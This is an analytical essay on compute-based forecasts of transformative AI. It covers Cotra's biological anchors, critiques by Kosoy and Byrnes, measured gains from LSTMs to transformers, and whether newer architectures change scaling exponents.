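For the evolution anchor, Cotra multiplies the time since the first neurons, about $10^{16}$ seconds, by the total computation in all animal brains at a typical moment, which she puts at $10^{25}$ FLOP per second. The second figure assumes $10^{21}$ creatures that each compute about as much as a nematode worm. The only assumption about AI is that researchers can search for intelligence at least as efficiently as natural selection did. That would hold under almost any paradigm, but the resulting estimate of about $10^{41}$ FLOP is more than 14 orders of magnitude above the compute used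 to train Grok 4, so it is useful mainly as a very loose upper bound.

The lifetime anchor starts from $10^{15}$ FLOP per second over a billion seconds, or about 32 years, which makes $10^{24}$ FLOP. Cotra raises this a thousandfold, partly because existing models need far more experience than people do. GPT-3 was trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, played for the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes. She then rules out amounts of compute that developers had already used without producing TAI, and assigns less probability to amounts they could easily have afforded. This moves the median from $10^{27}$ to $10^{28}$ FLOP.

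Evidence from current networks also affects how Cotra weights the anchors. She gives the lifetime anchor only 5% because, as she told Filan, it would take a real break from the way machine learning works. She doubts the genome anchor for a similar reason. If the relevant parameter count were the number of bytes in a genome, then by 2020 a few million dollars would have paid for a model that could learn a new video game in about an hour. Nobody had one, despite various attempts. Her neural network assumptions put the cost at about $200 million, which would explain why nobody had succeeded. A forecaster who expected a new paradigm could accept every biological figure in the table and still choose very different weights.

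### What "2020 algorithms" means

Cotra defines the compute requirement under "2020 algorithms" as the amount that would be enough for transformative AI if it suddenly became available in 2020 and researchers then had roughly two to five years to work out how to use it. They could design new architectures and training methods in that time, so the requirement is not tied to the methods that existed in 2020. It allows for progress that researchers could expect to make quickly, but not for a discovery that might take decades.

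This definition contains the forecast's main assumption, that some amount of compute in the biological range would be enough without a conceptual breakthrough. Cotra acknowledged in the interview that the model is of little use to anyone who rejects this. A person who gave the assumption a 10% chance would get at most a 10% chance of TAI this century. She thought breakthroughs might bring TAI forward but weren't necessary.

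The date in "2020 algorithms" is also imprecise. Filan asked whether the method would have given the same answer in another year, since the brain's computing speed doesn't change. Cotra agreed that someone could have made much the same argument in 1960 and might have centred the estimate in the same place, although algorithms were far worse then. Her comparison between human and natural designs is meant to tie the estimate to 2020. She also made the distribution for model size wide enough that ten years of algorithmic progress in either direction would make little difference. So the estimate is only loosely tied to current architectures, partly because it is too imprecise to distinguish 2010 architectures from 2020 ones.

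Cotra adjusts the compute requirement for later years in two ways, which she explains in a passage reprinted in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors*. First, steady improvements lower the requirement a little every year, though Astral Codex Ten judged in 2026 that her rate was much too slow. Second, breakthroughs can make an impossible training run feasible, so she reduces the chance that no anchor is enough from 10% in 2020 to 3% in 2100. When she removed the steady improvements during the interview, the probability of TAI by 2100 fell from about 80% to 60%. Removing the breakthroughs lowered it only to about 70%, and almost all of that change came late in the century.

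Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, questioned whether a requirement in "2020 FLOP" has a clear meaning, in a discussion of Eliezer Yudkowsky's broader critique of the method. If the algorithms of 2020 stop improving beyond some amount of compute and a later algorithm doesn't, matching the later algorithm with the old ones might take an astronomical amount of compute, or be impossible at any scale. There would then be no fixed ratio for converting between the compute each needs. Kosoy also saw no reason to assume that a brain-sized network trained with modern algorithms would perform like a brain, or that the compute needed by future algorithms would grow with model size as it does for modern ones.

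One reply is that more compute improves each algorithm only within some range, and researchers tend to find a new algorithm by the time the old one stops improving. Performance would then rise smoothly with compute as long as developers always used the best algorithm for the amount they had. Kosoy found it suspicious that such a relationship would hold across very different algorithms. Even if it did, it would mainly support a comparison with the brain's own compute, because AI would match the brain with equal compute if evolution found the best possible algorithm, and with less if evolution found a worse one. That reasoning supports the lifetime or evolution anchor, but not the assumption, to which Cotra gave most of the weight, that a brain-sized network would have the $P$, $K$ and $\alpha$ of today's networks.

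### If someone discovers a brain-like learning algorithm

Cotra considered letting the weights change over time, so that the lifetime anchor might have a 5% chance of being right in 2020 but 50% by 2080. She left this out because she would have had to invent the numbers and didn't think it was important. Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, works out what such a change would mean.

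He makes four assumptions for the sake of argument, though he doesn't entirely believe them. The first is that human intelligence comes mainly from a learning algorithm. The second is that this algorithm is fundamentally different from deep neural networks, not just another architecture. The third is that people could understand the algorithm, but nobody does yet. The fourth is that someone eventually will, and that this will lead to TAI.

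If a new algorithm learned the way people do, Cotra's main objections to the lifetime anchor would no longer be persuasive. She argued that the anchor doesn't fit how neural networks scale, but a different kind of algorithm might not scale the same way. She also argued that a company would already have trained a model that needed so little compute, but no company could have done so with an algorithm that nobody had discovered. The large amount of data that current models need would also be irrelevant, since the new algorithm should need about as much experience as a person does.

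Byrnes also rejects the thousandfold allowance for inefficiency. Carlsmith's figure is already an estimate of the compute needed to reproduce the brain's work on silicon chips, so Byrnes thinks an extra allowance for human engineering counts the same inefficiency twice. He expects the true factor to be well below 1, because programmers who understood the brain's algorithm could take many shortcuts. For example, if a group of 30 neurons produces a repeating rhythm, a programmer could replace it with a sine wave, which takes far less arithmetic than simulating every neuron and connection.

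He concludes that training could plausibly cost less than $10 million and that developers could plausibly go from understanding the algorithm to training TAI with it in under ten years. By "plausibly" he means a probability of more than about 25%. The training run itself might take about 140 days. AlphaStar's training run used $10^{23}$ FLOP over 14 days, so $10^{24}$ FLOP would take ten times as long at the same rate, provided that the new algorithm could be spread across as many chips.

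The sine wave is a convenient example because people already know what that circuit does, but it is little evidence of how much of the brain would simplify in the same way. His argument also depends heavily on his first assumption. Cotra thought babies might be born with useful expectations about faces, language and physical objects, which evolution took a very long time to produce. If much of human ability depends on these expectations, the learning algorithm alone would not be enough, and finding them might take a lot of extra compute.

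Byrnes recognises that Cotra explicitly set his scenario aside, so the two estimates don't strictly contradict each other. Hers covers what researchers could achieve within a few years of 2020, while his applies after a discovery that nobody can date. In his scenario compute is no longer the bottleneck, so comparing required compute with affordable compute can't predict when TAI will arrive. Both estimates start from the brain and about 30 years of learning, but Cotra's median is $10^{28}$ FLOP and Byrnes expects less than $10^{24}$, mostly because they assume different learning algorithms.

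## How the switch from LSTMs to transformers changed the scaling curve

The switch from LSTMs to transformers, which began in 2017, is the best-measured change of architecture in language modelling. Researchers have trained both on the same text and compared their scaling curves. These comparisons let forecasters calculate how much error would have come from extrapolating the LSTM curve.

### Constant gains and growing gains

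Suppose that reducible loss falls with training compute as $aC^{-p}$ under an old method and as $bC^{-q}$ under a new one. The constants $a$ and $b$ set the heights of the two curves, and the exponents $p$ and $q$ set their slopes. If the old method has a budget of $C$ and the compute-equivalent gain is $f$, the new method reaches the same loss with $C/f$:

$$b\left(\frac{C}{f}\right)^{-q} = a\,C^{-p}$$

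Solving for $f$ gives

$$f(C) = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/q} C^{\,1-p/q}$$

If $p = q$, the exponent on $C$ is zero, so the gain is the same at every scale. The two curves are parallel lines on a log-log plot, and a forecaster can account for the new method by dividing by one number. If $q$ is larger than $p$, the lines spread apart and the gain grows with compute.

A constant tenfold gain would reduce the compute that the model in the earlier example needs to write a convincing scientific paper from $10^{31}$ to $10^{30}$ FLOP. It would also reduce a requirement of $10^{25}$ or $10^{40}$ FLOP by a factor of ten.

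A steeper curve saves more compute the further the target is below Chinchilla's reducible loss. The example requires a 14.8-fold cut in that loss, which takes 7.6 orders of magnitude more compute than Chinchilla used if the compute exponent is 0.154. If the exponent rises to 0.18 and the curve still passes through Chinchilla's result, the cut takes 6.5 orders of magnitude more, which is also a saving of about one order of magnitude.

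| Cut in Chinchilla's reducible loss | Extra compute at exponent 0.154 | Extra compute at exponent 0.18 | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | $10^{3.1}$ | $10^{2.7}$ | 3 times |
| 14.8-fold | $10^{7.6}$ | $10^{6.5}$ | 13 times |
| 100-fold | $10^{13.0}$ | $10^{11.1}$ | 75 times |

The corrected fit to Hoffmann and colleagues' runs raised the exponent by nearly as much, with no change of architecture at all.

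### Measuring the transformer's advantage

The trend that Ho and colleagues measured implies that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 in about a decade. Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain that figure. If it is right, it should be possible to trace the savings to parts of a modern transformer.

The first experiments changed one component at a time in a small transformer of 3.6 million parameters and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Normalisation keeps the numbers inside the model in a stable range, and moving it from after each block of computation to before it gave the biggest gain, cutting the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. Using the AdamW optimiser instead of plain gradient descent cut it by a factor of 1.67, and rotary encoding, a newer way of marking each token's position, by a factor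 of 1.44. The choice of learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5%.

The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM, predicts that a modern transformer should be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9. For the four improvements made after 2017, the product was 3.55 and the measured gain was 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which might run worse than the original Model T because the parts don't fit together. Even with generous allowances for innovations they couldn't test, they estimated a total gain of less than 100-fold at small scale.

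They then trained models of different sizes to see whether the gains grew. The transformers had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters and the LSTMs between 1.6 and 20.5 million. Both kinds trained on web text, with equal effort spent on tuning their learning rates. After subtracting an estimated floor of 1.9 from the loss, Gundlach and colleagues fitted these curves to the best results from $10^{16}$ FLOP upwards:

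$$\text{LSTM: } 39.7\,C^{-0.067} \qquad \text{Transformer: } 86.2\,C^{-0.093}$$

Putting these constants into the formula for the gain gives

$$f(C) \approx 0.00024\,C^{0.28}$$

so the transformer's advantage nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. At a reducible loss of 3.4, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. At 2.5 it needed 29 times as much, and extrapolating to the compute levels of 2017 gives 77. (The rounded constants printed here give slightly lower figures, about 7 and 25 for the first two.) The choice of optimiser, by contrast, gave about the same gain at every scale tested.

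The second change whose gain depends on scale is the correction to the split between parameters and data. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain without running experiments. They assumed that Hoffmann and colleagues' law is correct and worked out how much compute a developer would waste by following Kaplan and colleagues' advice. As compute grows, the waste first shrinks, because the advice was close to right at the scales where Kaplan and colleagues had tested it, and then grows again. It is 3.7-fold at 2023 levels of compute. The estimate depends on developers having followed Kaplan and colleagues' rule and then switched to Hoffmann and colleagues', but for many models nobody outside the companies knows whether they did.

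All the changes together give a 3,360-fold gain over an LSTM when extrapolated to 2023. The switch to transformers trained on Kaplan's rule contributes a factor of 352, and the corrected split contributes a further factor of 3.7. These two changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, where multipliers add. The other changes, including mixture-of-experts, contribute a combined factor of about 2.6.

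That leaves a factor of 6.5 between 3,360 and 22,000. Better training data (up to a factor of 3) and better ways of cutting text into tokens (a factor of 1.68) could explain most of it, but Gundlach and colleagues left both out as too uncertain. They also cite an argument by Whitfill that the 22,000 could be about ten times too high, because newer models tended to use both better algorithms and more compute, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate.

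### How firm the measurement is

At 40 tokens per parameter, the largest transformer in the experiments took only roughly $2 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP to train, so the figures for 2023 extend the curves four or five orders of magnitude beyond the data. Small changes in the fit therefore have large effects on those figures. In the first version of the paper, from November 2025, the total gain by 2023 was 6,930, about twice the current figure, although the gap measured at small scale barely changed between versions.

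Gundlach and colleagues used single-layer LSTMs because one layer beat two at both the smallest and the largest sizes they tried, and also gave a steeper scaling curve. They left out later variants of the LSTM. They acknowledge that researchers took years to learn how to scale transformers well, and that a similar effort on LSTMs might narrow the gap.

The test probably also favours the LSTM because it uses passages of only 128 tokens. LSTMs fall behind mainly on later tokens, so a test on longer passages might have shown a bigger gap.

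Other studies disagree about whether architecture affects the slope. Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that transformers also scale more steeply than LSTMs on speech, but Gundlach and colleagues cite two other studies that found little difference in exponents between architectures. The evidence that the transformer's curve is steeper seems fairly good, but the size of the difference, on which every extrapolated figure depends, is much less certain.

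### Why other estimates are lower

Ho and colleagues estimated in March 2024 that the transformer brought a gain of 7.2, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 45.7. They raised the estimate to 9.6, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 34.5, in the version published at the NeurIPS conference later that year. Gundlach and colleagues write that Ho and colleagues credit the transformer with a gain of 60, but that figure comes from an older result by Hernandez and Brown, which Ho and colleagues quote as 61. Hernandez and Brown compared a 2017 transformer with a 2014 translation model on English-to-French translation.

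Their method could hardly have found a gain that grows with scale, because it assumed that a transformer multiplies the reducible loss by a constant. In the notation above, this lets $b$ differ from $a$ but keeps $p$ equal to $q$. They compared 103 published transformers with 127 other models, and the best fit was a 5.4% reduction in loss. Their fitted curves are so flat that an older architecture would need almost ten times the compute to match that reduction. The estimated compute gain is a factor of 8.4 at $10^{22}$ FLOP and 9.6 at $10^{25}$, so it is nearly constant across a thousandfold range.

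The two results are therefore less contradictory than they look. If the true gain rises with compute, fitting a constant gain gives an average over the language models in the data, many of which were small. Ho and colleagues also tried measuring the pace of progress after excluding transformers from their data, but this removed nearly half of it and made the result too noisy to use.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025) estimates that the transformer made training 20 to 50 times more compute-efficient, using figures from the paper that introduced it. The smaller of the original transformers took $3.3 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP to train and did at least as well at translation as an earlier system that had taken $7.7 \times 10^{19}$, or 23 times as much. The larger one took $2.3 \times 10^{19}$ and roughly matched a non-LSTM system that had taken $1.2 \times 10^{21}$, or 52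 times as much. The second comparison overstates the transformer's gain because the older system was an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several separately trained networks.

Sanderson and colleagues draw the same distinction as Gundlach and colleagues, between "compute-independent" advances that help at every scale and "compute-dependent" ones that pay off mainly at large scale. They tested it on language models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters:

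| Change | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus a faster implementation of attention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The first three rows are advances that Sanderson and colleagues class as compute-independent, yet their combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. The last two rows are simplified forms of attention, which they class as compute-dependent. As predicted, these went from harmful to nearly neutral, but they never became an improvement. The table is also internally inconsistent, because both simplified forms reached a lower loss than the unmodified model at the larger size, which by Sanderson and colleagues' definition should make the gain at least 1. With only two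 sizes, and training that stopped long before the models had finished improving, the experiment provides little evidence about what happens at the frontier.

### What a forecaster in 2016 would have predicted

Imagine a forecaster in 2016 who had the LSTM curve that Gundlach and colleagues later fitted, and wanted to know how much compute it would take to reach some much lower loss. For the target, take the loss that the transformer curve gives at Chinchilla's training budget of $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP:

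$$86.2 \times (5.9 \times 10^{23})^{-0.093} \approx 0.53$$

(This is higher than the reducible loss of 0.25 in the earlier example because the two fits use different text and different tokens.) The forecaster would then ask how much compute an LSTM needs to get there:

$$\left(\frac{39.7}{0.53}\right)^{1/0.067} \approx 9 \times 10^{27} \text{ FLOP}$$

The prediction is about 16,000 times too high. If physical compute grows by a factor of 4.5 a year, that is an error of more than six years. For nearer targets the same method does much better:

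| Compute the transformer needs (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Compute predicted from LSTMs (FLOP) | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{17}$ | 2.26 | $4 \times 10^{18}$ | 37 times |
| $10^{19}$ | 1.47 | $2 \times 10^{21}$ | 220 times |
| $10^{21}$ | 0.96 | $1 \times 10^{24}$ | 1,300 times |
| $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ | 0.53 | $9 \times 10^{27}$ | 16,000 times |

These overestimates are larger than the gains quoted above for similar amounts of compute, because they start from the transformer's budget instead of the LSTM's. A transformer can match an LSTM run of $10^{19}$ FLOP with about 50 times less compute. But an LSTM needs 220 times as much compute to match a transformer run of $10^{19}$ FLOP, because its scaling curve is flatter. The two numbers would be the same if the gain were constant. Because it isn't, a statement such as "transformers are 50 times as efficient" is incomplete unless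 it specifies which architecture's budget it refers to.

A forecaster could have corrected the prediction only by measuring the transformer at several scales and noticing that its slope differed from the LSTM's. Someone who tested both architectures only at the smallest scale in 2017, found a gain of 7.9 and treated it as constant would have lowered the prediction to about $10^{27}$ FLOP, still 2,000 times too high.

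The factor of 16,000 is best read as three to five orders of magnitude, because the fitted slopes are uncertain. If the LSTM exponent were 0.072 instead of 0.067, with the curve passing through the same point at $10^{17}$ FLOP, the predicted compute for an LSTM to reach Chinchilla's loss would fall from $9 \times 10^{27}$ to $1.6 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP. A forecaster in 2016 would also have had worse data, because LSTMs of that period were usually trained on small collections of text, with settings designed to stop them memorising it. Gundlach and colleagues got noticeably better results by switching those settings off.

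A successor to the transformer could cause the same kind of error. The switch from LSTMs to transformers raised the exponent by about 39%. If a new architecture matched the transformer at Chinchilla's compute budget and raised the exponent in the same proportion, from 0.154 to 0.214, the estimate of $10^{31}$ FLOP in the example would fall by a factor of about 130.

### Why the rate of progress depends on the reference

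When gains depend on scale, the yearly rate of algorithmic progress depends on which old algorithm one compares with.

Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers, identical in design but trained with more compute every year. Each model has a gain of 2 over ordinary dense transformers, so algorithmic progress is zero by that measure. The gain over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, even though the design never changes. This gain is a power of compute, so it grows exponentially whenever compute does, and on a graph it looks like the result of a steady stream of new ideas.

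Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses figures from the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper to show how much of the measured progress could depend on scale. As compute grew between 2017 and 2025, the efficiency gain over an LSTM reached 21,400-fold, doubling about every 7 months. With compute held at $10^{18}$ FLOP, the gain would have reached only 155-fold, doubling every 13 months. Almost all of that smaller gain comes from the transformer itself. Forethought adds that later studies of mixture-of-experts have found gains that also grow with compute, in which case the share of progress that depends on scale would be even higher.

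The estimated gain is much smaller when counted from after the transformer's introduction. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post that draws on Gundlach and colleagues' results, puts the gain from all other changes to the core learning algorithm at maybe a factor of 10 since 2018.

The choice of reference architecture matters for top-down estimates. The Direct Approach calculates its compute requirement from the scaling law for transformers, so the requirement already reflects their steeper slope. The relevant rate of algorithmic progress is therefore how fast algorithms improve on those transformers. A rate measured from 2012 onwards also includes the gap between transformers and LSTMs, which widens as compute grows. To that extent, a forecast using this rate counts the same growth in compute twice, once as compute and once as better algorithms.

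Ho and colleagues gave a similar warning when they published their trend. They had not observed a 22,000-fold gain, or even a 10,000-fold one, between any two models in their data, and they noted that extrapolating the trend ignores how the value of an innovation changes with scale. They also said their results can't predict how well a model trained on a small budget would perform. The later version of the paper widened the range for the halving time from 5–14 months to 2–22 months. A forecaster who takes a single yearly rate from this work has to assume that the rate is well measured and means the same thing for transformers as it did for the models they replaced.

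## Whether today's alternatives to the transformer scale differently

If a successor to the transformer has a steeper scaling curve, today's top-down estimates are too high, just as estimates based on LSTMs would have been. As of late 2026, developers have changed many parts of the transformer without replacing it, and researchers disagree about whether such changes can affect the curve's slope.

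### How much of the transformer remains

Shanghai AI Laboratory's technical report *Intern-S2-Mobius* (2026) presents an alternative design but still calls the transformer the most prevalent and powerful architecture to date. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the architectures of their leading models, so the evidence comes mostly from developers who release theirs.

Many of those models replace the single feed-forward block with mixture-of-experts, and most attention layers with layers that need less compute. Standard attention keeps a record of every earlier token and compares each new token with all of them, so the total work grows with the square of the passage length. Linear attention and the related state-space layers instead keep a fixed-size summary and update it with each token. The summary resembles an LSTM's memory, but each new summary is a weighted sum of the old one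 and the new information, which lets a chip process a whole training passage at once.

Alibaba's Qwen3.5 combines linear attention with some full attention layers, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 similarly combines state-space layers with some full attention layers. vLLM's *Intern S2 Preview*, a guide to a model that Shanghai AI Laboratory built on Qwen3.5, lists 36 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for any one token, and 256 experts. These hybrids are still similar to the 2017 transformer. Each layer has the same two steps, and pre-training still minimises next-token loss.

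The operation count by Kaplan and colleagues can be used to estimate how much compute linear attention saves. Comparing tokens with one another increases the usual six FLOP per parameter per token by a fraction of about $n/(12m)$, where $n$ is the passage length in tokens and $m$ is the model's width, or how many numbers represent each token. With a width of 8,192 and training passages of 2,048 tokens, the increase is 2%. At the same width, with passages of 262,144 tokens, the longest that the Intern-S2 models accept, the comparisons take 2.7 times as much compute as everything else. Replacing three quarters of the attention layers with linear attention therefore saves very little when pre-training on short passages, but a lot when the finished model reads long documents or reasons at length.

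### Why it has lasted

Part of the reason is that LSTMs and similar networks are hard to train, as *Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* (2026) explains. The training program has to run through a passage in order and then send corrections back through every step. There may be thousands of steps, and a correction can shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control along the way. A transformer connects any two tokens directly and handles all positions in parallel.

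The same paper proposes a way around this. A transformer first learns to compress the past into a memory that helps predict what comes next. The recurrent network then only has to learn how to turn each memory into the next one, so it can train on every step of a passage at once. This worked better than the standard method on short stories, read one character at a time, and on small images, read one pixel at a time. But the experiments only compare ways of training recurrent networks, and the transformer that supplies the memories limits how well the network can perform in the first phase of training. The results therefore don't show whether a recurrent network trained this way could outperform transformers at scale.

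Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models and has since founded a company called Core Automation, thinks the transformer has lasted mainly because alternatives have been difficult and expensive to try. An article by 许 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *前OpenAI研究副总裁：人类研究员的时间还剩2年，整个AI研究迅速走向自动化*, reports his explanation. Code for a new architecture used to be very hard to write. Even if a small test worked, scaling it up required compute and staff that large companies preferred to devote to the design they already trusted. If he is right, the transformer's long dominance is only weak evidence that nothing better exists, because few alternatives have had a fair test.

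### The case for fixed exponents

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that changing the architecture usually won't change the slope. They split the loss of a large, well-trained model into a floor and three penalties:

$$L = L_0 + \frac{c_\tau}{\tau^{1/3}} + \frac{c_m}{m} + \frac{c_\ell}{\ell}$$

- $\tau$ is training time, counted as the sum of the learning rates over all steps. The model turns its scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which approaches certainty only as the scores grow without limit. As predictions become more confident, the corrections shrink, and this slows learning to a power of one third.
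- $m$ is the width. A model stores far more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts overlap and interfere with each other. Doubling the width halves the resulting error.
- $\ell$ is the number of layers. Liu and Gore think most layers do similar work and average out one another's errors, so doubling the depth also halves the error from this source.

The coefficients depend on the data and the details of the architecture, but the exponents don't. Since the number of parameters is about $12m^2\ell$, the width and depth penalties together shrink as $N^{-1/3}$ when the model has the best shape. If every step uses fresh text, training time grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, so the remaining penalty shrinks as $D^{-1/3}$. With $\alpha = \beta = 1/3$, the rule for the best split of compute gives

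$$L - L_0 \propto C^{-1/6}$$

Halving the reducible loss then takes $2^6 = 64$ times as much compute. The exponent of 0.167 is between the 0.155 and 0.178 from the two fits to Hoffmann and colleagues' runs.

Liu and Gore show that their formula fits those runs and two other model families, Pythia and Farseer. When they let the exponent for training time vary in four Pythia models, they got values between 0.31 and 0.37. The Pythia models cover too narrow a range of widths and depths to test the other two exponents well. Liu and Gore call the whole theory a hypothesis that needs more verification. The theory predicts that mixture-of-experts and looped transformers, which run the same layers several times, will change only the coefficients if the three mechanisms still apply.

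Experiments on simpler data support only part of this. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained small transformers to predict random walks, which are sequences of random steps between connected points on a graph. The loss followed a power law even though the data contained none, so a scaling law need not come from patterns in human text. But the exponents, about 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data, were very different from those for language. When they simplified language in stages, the model-size exponent changed steadily and the data exponent stayed near one half, not one third. Most of the models had two layers and may be too small for Liu and Gore's formula to apply.

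### Transformers that grow during training

In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) report that some architectural changes alter the slope. They divide a transformer into an opening block, a core and a closing block. Their best design starts training with two passes through the core and switches to four partway through. The new passes begin as copies of the trained core and then learn separately. The idea is that a network learns simple patterns first, so training it at full depth from the start wastes compute.

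Chen and colleagues' second change addresses a known weakness of deep transformers. Each layer adds its result to a running total, and the total grows with depth, so later layers alter it less and less. Between passes, they insert a "boundary operator" that rescales the total and adds back the output of the opening block. This requires almost no extra compute.

They trained each design at seven or eight sizes, up to about $10^{20}$ FLOP, and tuned the settings separately for each one. The table shows how many times more compute a standard transformer needs to reach the same loss.

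| Design | At $10^{18}$ FLOP | At $10^{20}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer with more layers | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Boundary operator only | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Boundary operator and two separate core passes | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| The same, growing to four passes | 1.30 | 1.55 |

Extra layers alone give a constant gain, while the operator and growth give gains that increase with compute. The fitted exponent is 5% higher for the growing transformer (0.1168) than for the standard one (0.1113), whereas switching from LSTMs to transformers raised it by 39%. Looping does not account for the higher exponent. When all passes share one set of parameters, the model needs about 15% more compute than the growing model with separate copies, at every scale tested.

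To check the trend, Chen and colleagues trained a growing model with 7.4 billion parameters on $1.23 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, and its loss was slightly better than predicted. The model also matched the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on 22 tasks while using about 20 times less compute. Chen and colleagues call this comparison indicative, because the two models learned from different data and GPT-3's score is an estimate from a separate evaluation. Little of the 20-fold difference comes from growth, since their fitted curves suggest that a modern standard transformer would need only 2.5 to 3.5 times as much compute as the growing model to match the GPT-3 models. The remaining factor of five to eight presumably reflects better data and other improvements since 2020.

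The results also depend on careful tuning. With settings tuned for a standard transformer, the boundary operator still helped, but its gain no longer grew with scale. Using the same learning rate at every size, by contrast, made the new designs look better than they were. The first finding fits Tworek's explanation, since a quick trial with settings tuned for a transformer could easily have missed a better scaling slope.

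Looping is more useful when text is scarce. Chen and colleagues trained models on the same 100 million tokens ten times, and the best number of loops rose from about one to seven as compute increased. Adding loops matched the best loss of a carefully tuned larger model while using 2.2 times less compute. They suggest that a model overfits through its stored parameters, and extra loops add none. A developer who can't find the 41 quadrillion fresh tokens needed in the earlier example might therefore prefer a looped model, even though looping has no advantage on fresh text.

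### Whether the two results conflict

On Liu and Gore's formula, the savings in the table should not grow. Chen and colleagues increase width and depth together and keep the number of tokens in proportion to the number of parameters, so all three penalties shrink at the same rate. A lower $c_\ell$ would then save the same fraction of compute at every scale. An error in the estimated floor of the loss can't easily explain the growth either, because the table compares models at equal loss. (The exponents themselves are more fragile. Barkeshli and colleagues found that leaving out the floor can make an exponent less than half its true size.)

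But Liu and Gore's prediction applies only if the mechanisms stay the same, and both of Chen and colleagues' changes are meant to get more out of depth. Liu and Gore describe another possible regime, in which each layer does one small step of a longer computation and the depth penalty falls as $1/\ell^3$. The new designs seem to use their layers differently. At $10^{20}$ FLOP, a standard 24-layer transformer's prediction had almost stopped changing by layer 20, while a transformer with the boundary operator used all 24 layers. The growing model ended with 36 layers and used all of them. When Chen and colleagues widened models without deepening them, the operator's gain stopped growing with scale. Measuring the depth penalty separately for each design would show whether its exponent had changed.

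The disagreement is also small compared with the precision of the theory. Liu and Gore's time exponent is "fixed" at about one third but ranges from 0.31 to 0.37, a wider spread than the 5% difference between the exponents of Chen and colleagues' two designs. The exponent for Chen and colleagues' standard transformer is more puzzling, because it is a third below the predicted 1/6. Liu and Gore expect early training to follow shallower slopes that depend on the data. If these runs are still in that phase, the growing model may be getting through it sooner, and the two curves could become parallel later. The 7.4-billion-parameter run shows no sign of this, but it extends the range by only one order of magnitude.

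Other studies, as Chen and colleagues summarise them, also have mixed results. One set of scaling laws for mixture-of-experts models predicts an advantage over dense models that grows with the budget, and a recent study of looped mixture-of-experts models found growing gains on proprietary data. Another study found that looping made models strictly worse at equal depth once researchers had optimised both model size and data. Architecture seems to affect the slope up to about $10^{21}$ FLOP, but the evidence is much weaker for the compute that TAI might need.

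### Bets on a successor

Mobius, the design in *Intern-S2-Mobius*, changes where a model stores its knowledge. In a standard transformer, every layer has its own feed-forward block, which researchers usually regard as the layer's store of knowledge. Information flows only forwards through the layers, so a late layer can't use what an early layer stores. To use that earlier store again, the model has to write a token and restart from the first layer. Mobius pools the blocks into one store that every attention layer can use, and it updates its internal vectors over several rounds before writing several tokens at once.

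The model still uses familiar parts. SGLang's guide to running it, *Intern S2 Mobius*, lists 30 layers of linear attention, 10 of full attention, and a store of 2,560 experts, of which 8 are active for each token. The technical report argues that cheaper forms of attention sacrifice a good deal of capability, but the model uses linear attention, one of those cheaper forms, in three quarters of its layers.

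The team trained two 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, a Mobius and a transformer, on about a trillion tokens. Mobius reached the transformer's final score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with 62.6% of the data. That would cut training compute by a factor of 1.6 if both models use the same number of FLOP per token. The comparison covers only one model size, so it can't show whether the saving would grow with model size, and it measures a test score instead of the loss.

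For a larger test, the team converted a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to the new design and trained it on another trillion tokens, followed by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The converted model answered questions almost four times as fast as Qwen3.5, mainly because it wrote shorter chains of reasoning. On one algebra question, it used 516 tokens and Qwen3.5 used 2,364. Its average score on nine general tests was slightly higher, at 67.9 against 65.1, although it did worse on two of them.

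It is hard to tell how much of this comes from the architecture, because the original Qwen3.5 did not get the extra training. For example, the score rose from 4 to 51 on a test of following instructions in biology, which looks more like the effect of new training data than of a shared store. Fine-tuning can also teach a model to write shorter answers. A fairer comparison would give an unconverted Qwen3.5 the same extra training.

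Core Automation wants to develop architectures that scale better than transformers and learning algorithms that go beyond pre-training and reinforcement learning, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*. Tworek once thought large-scale reinforcement learning was the last missing piece, but 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026) reports that he no longer believes it has led to artificial general intelligence. He now regards the transformer itself as the bottleneck. Axios (2026) reported in August that the company was trying to raise up to $500 million.

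Tworek expects progress now because AI agents have made experimental code quick to write. He hopes to cut the time for an experiment from a month to a day, according to 许's article. This would remove one of the obstacles he describes, but it wouldn't make the training runs cheaper. Chen and colleagues had to tune every design separately and train it at many sizes to detect a 5% change in the exponent.

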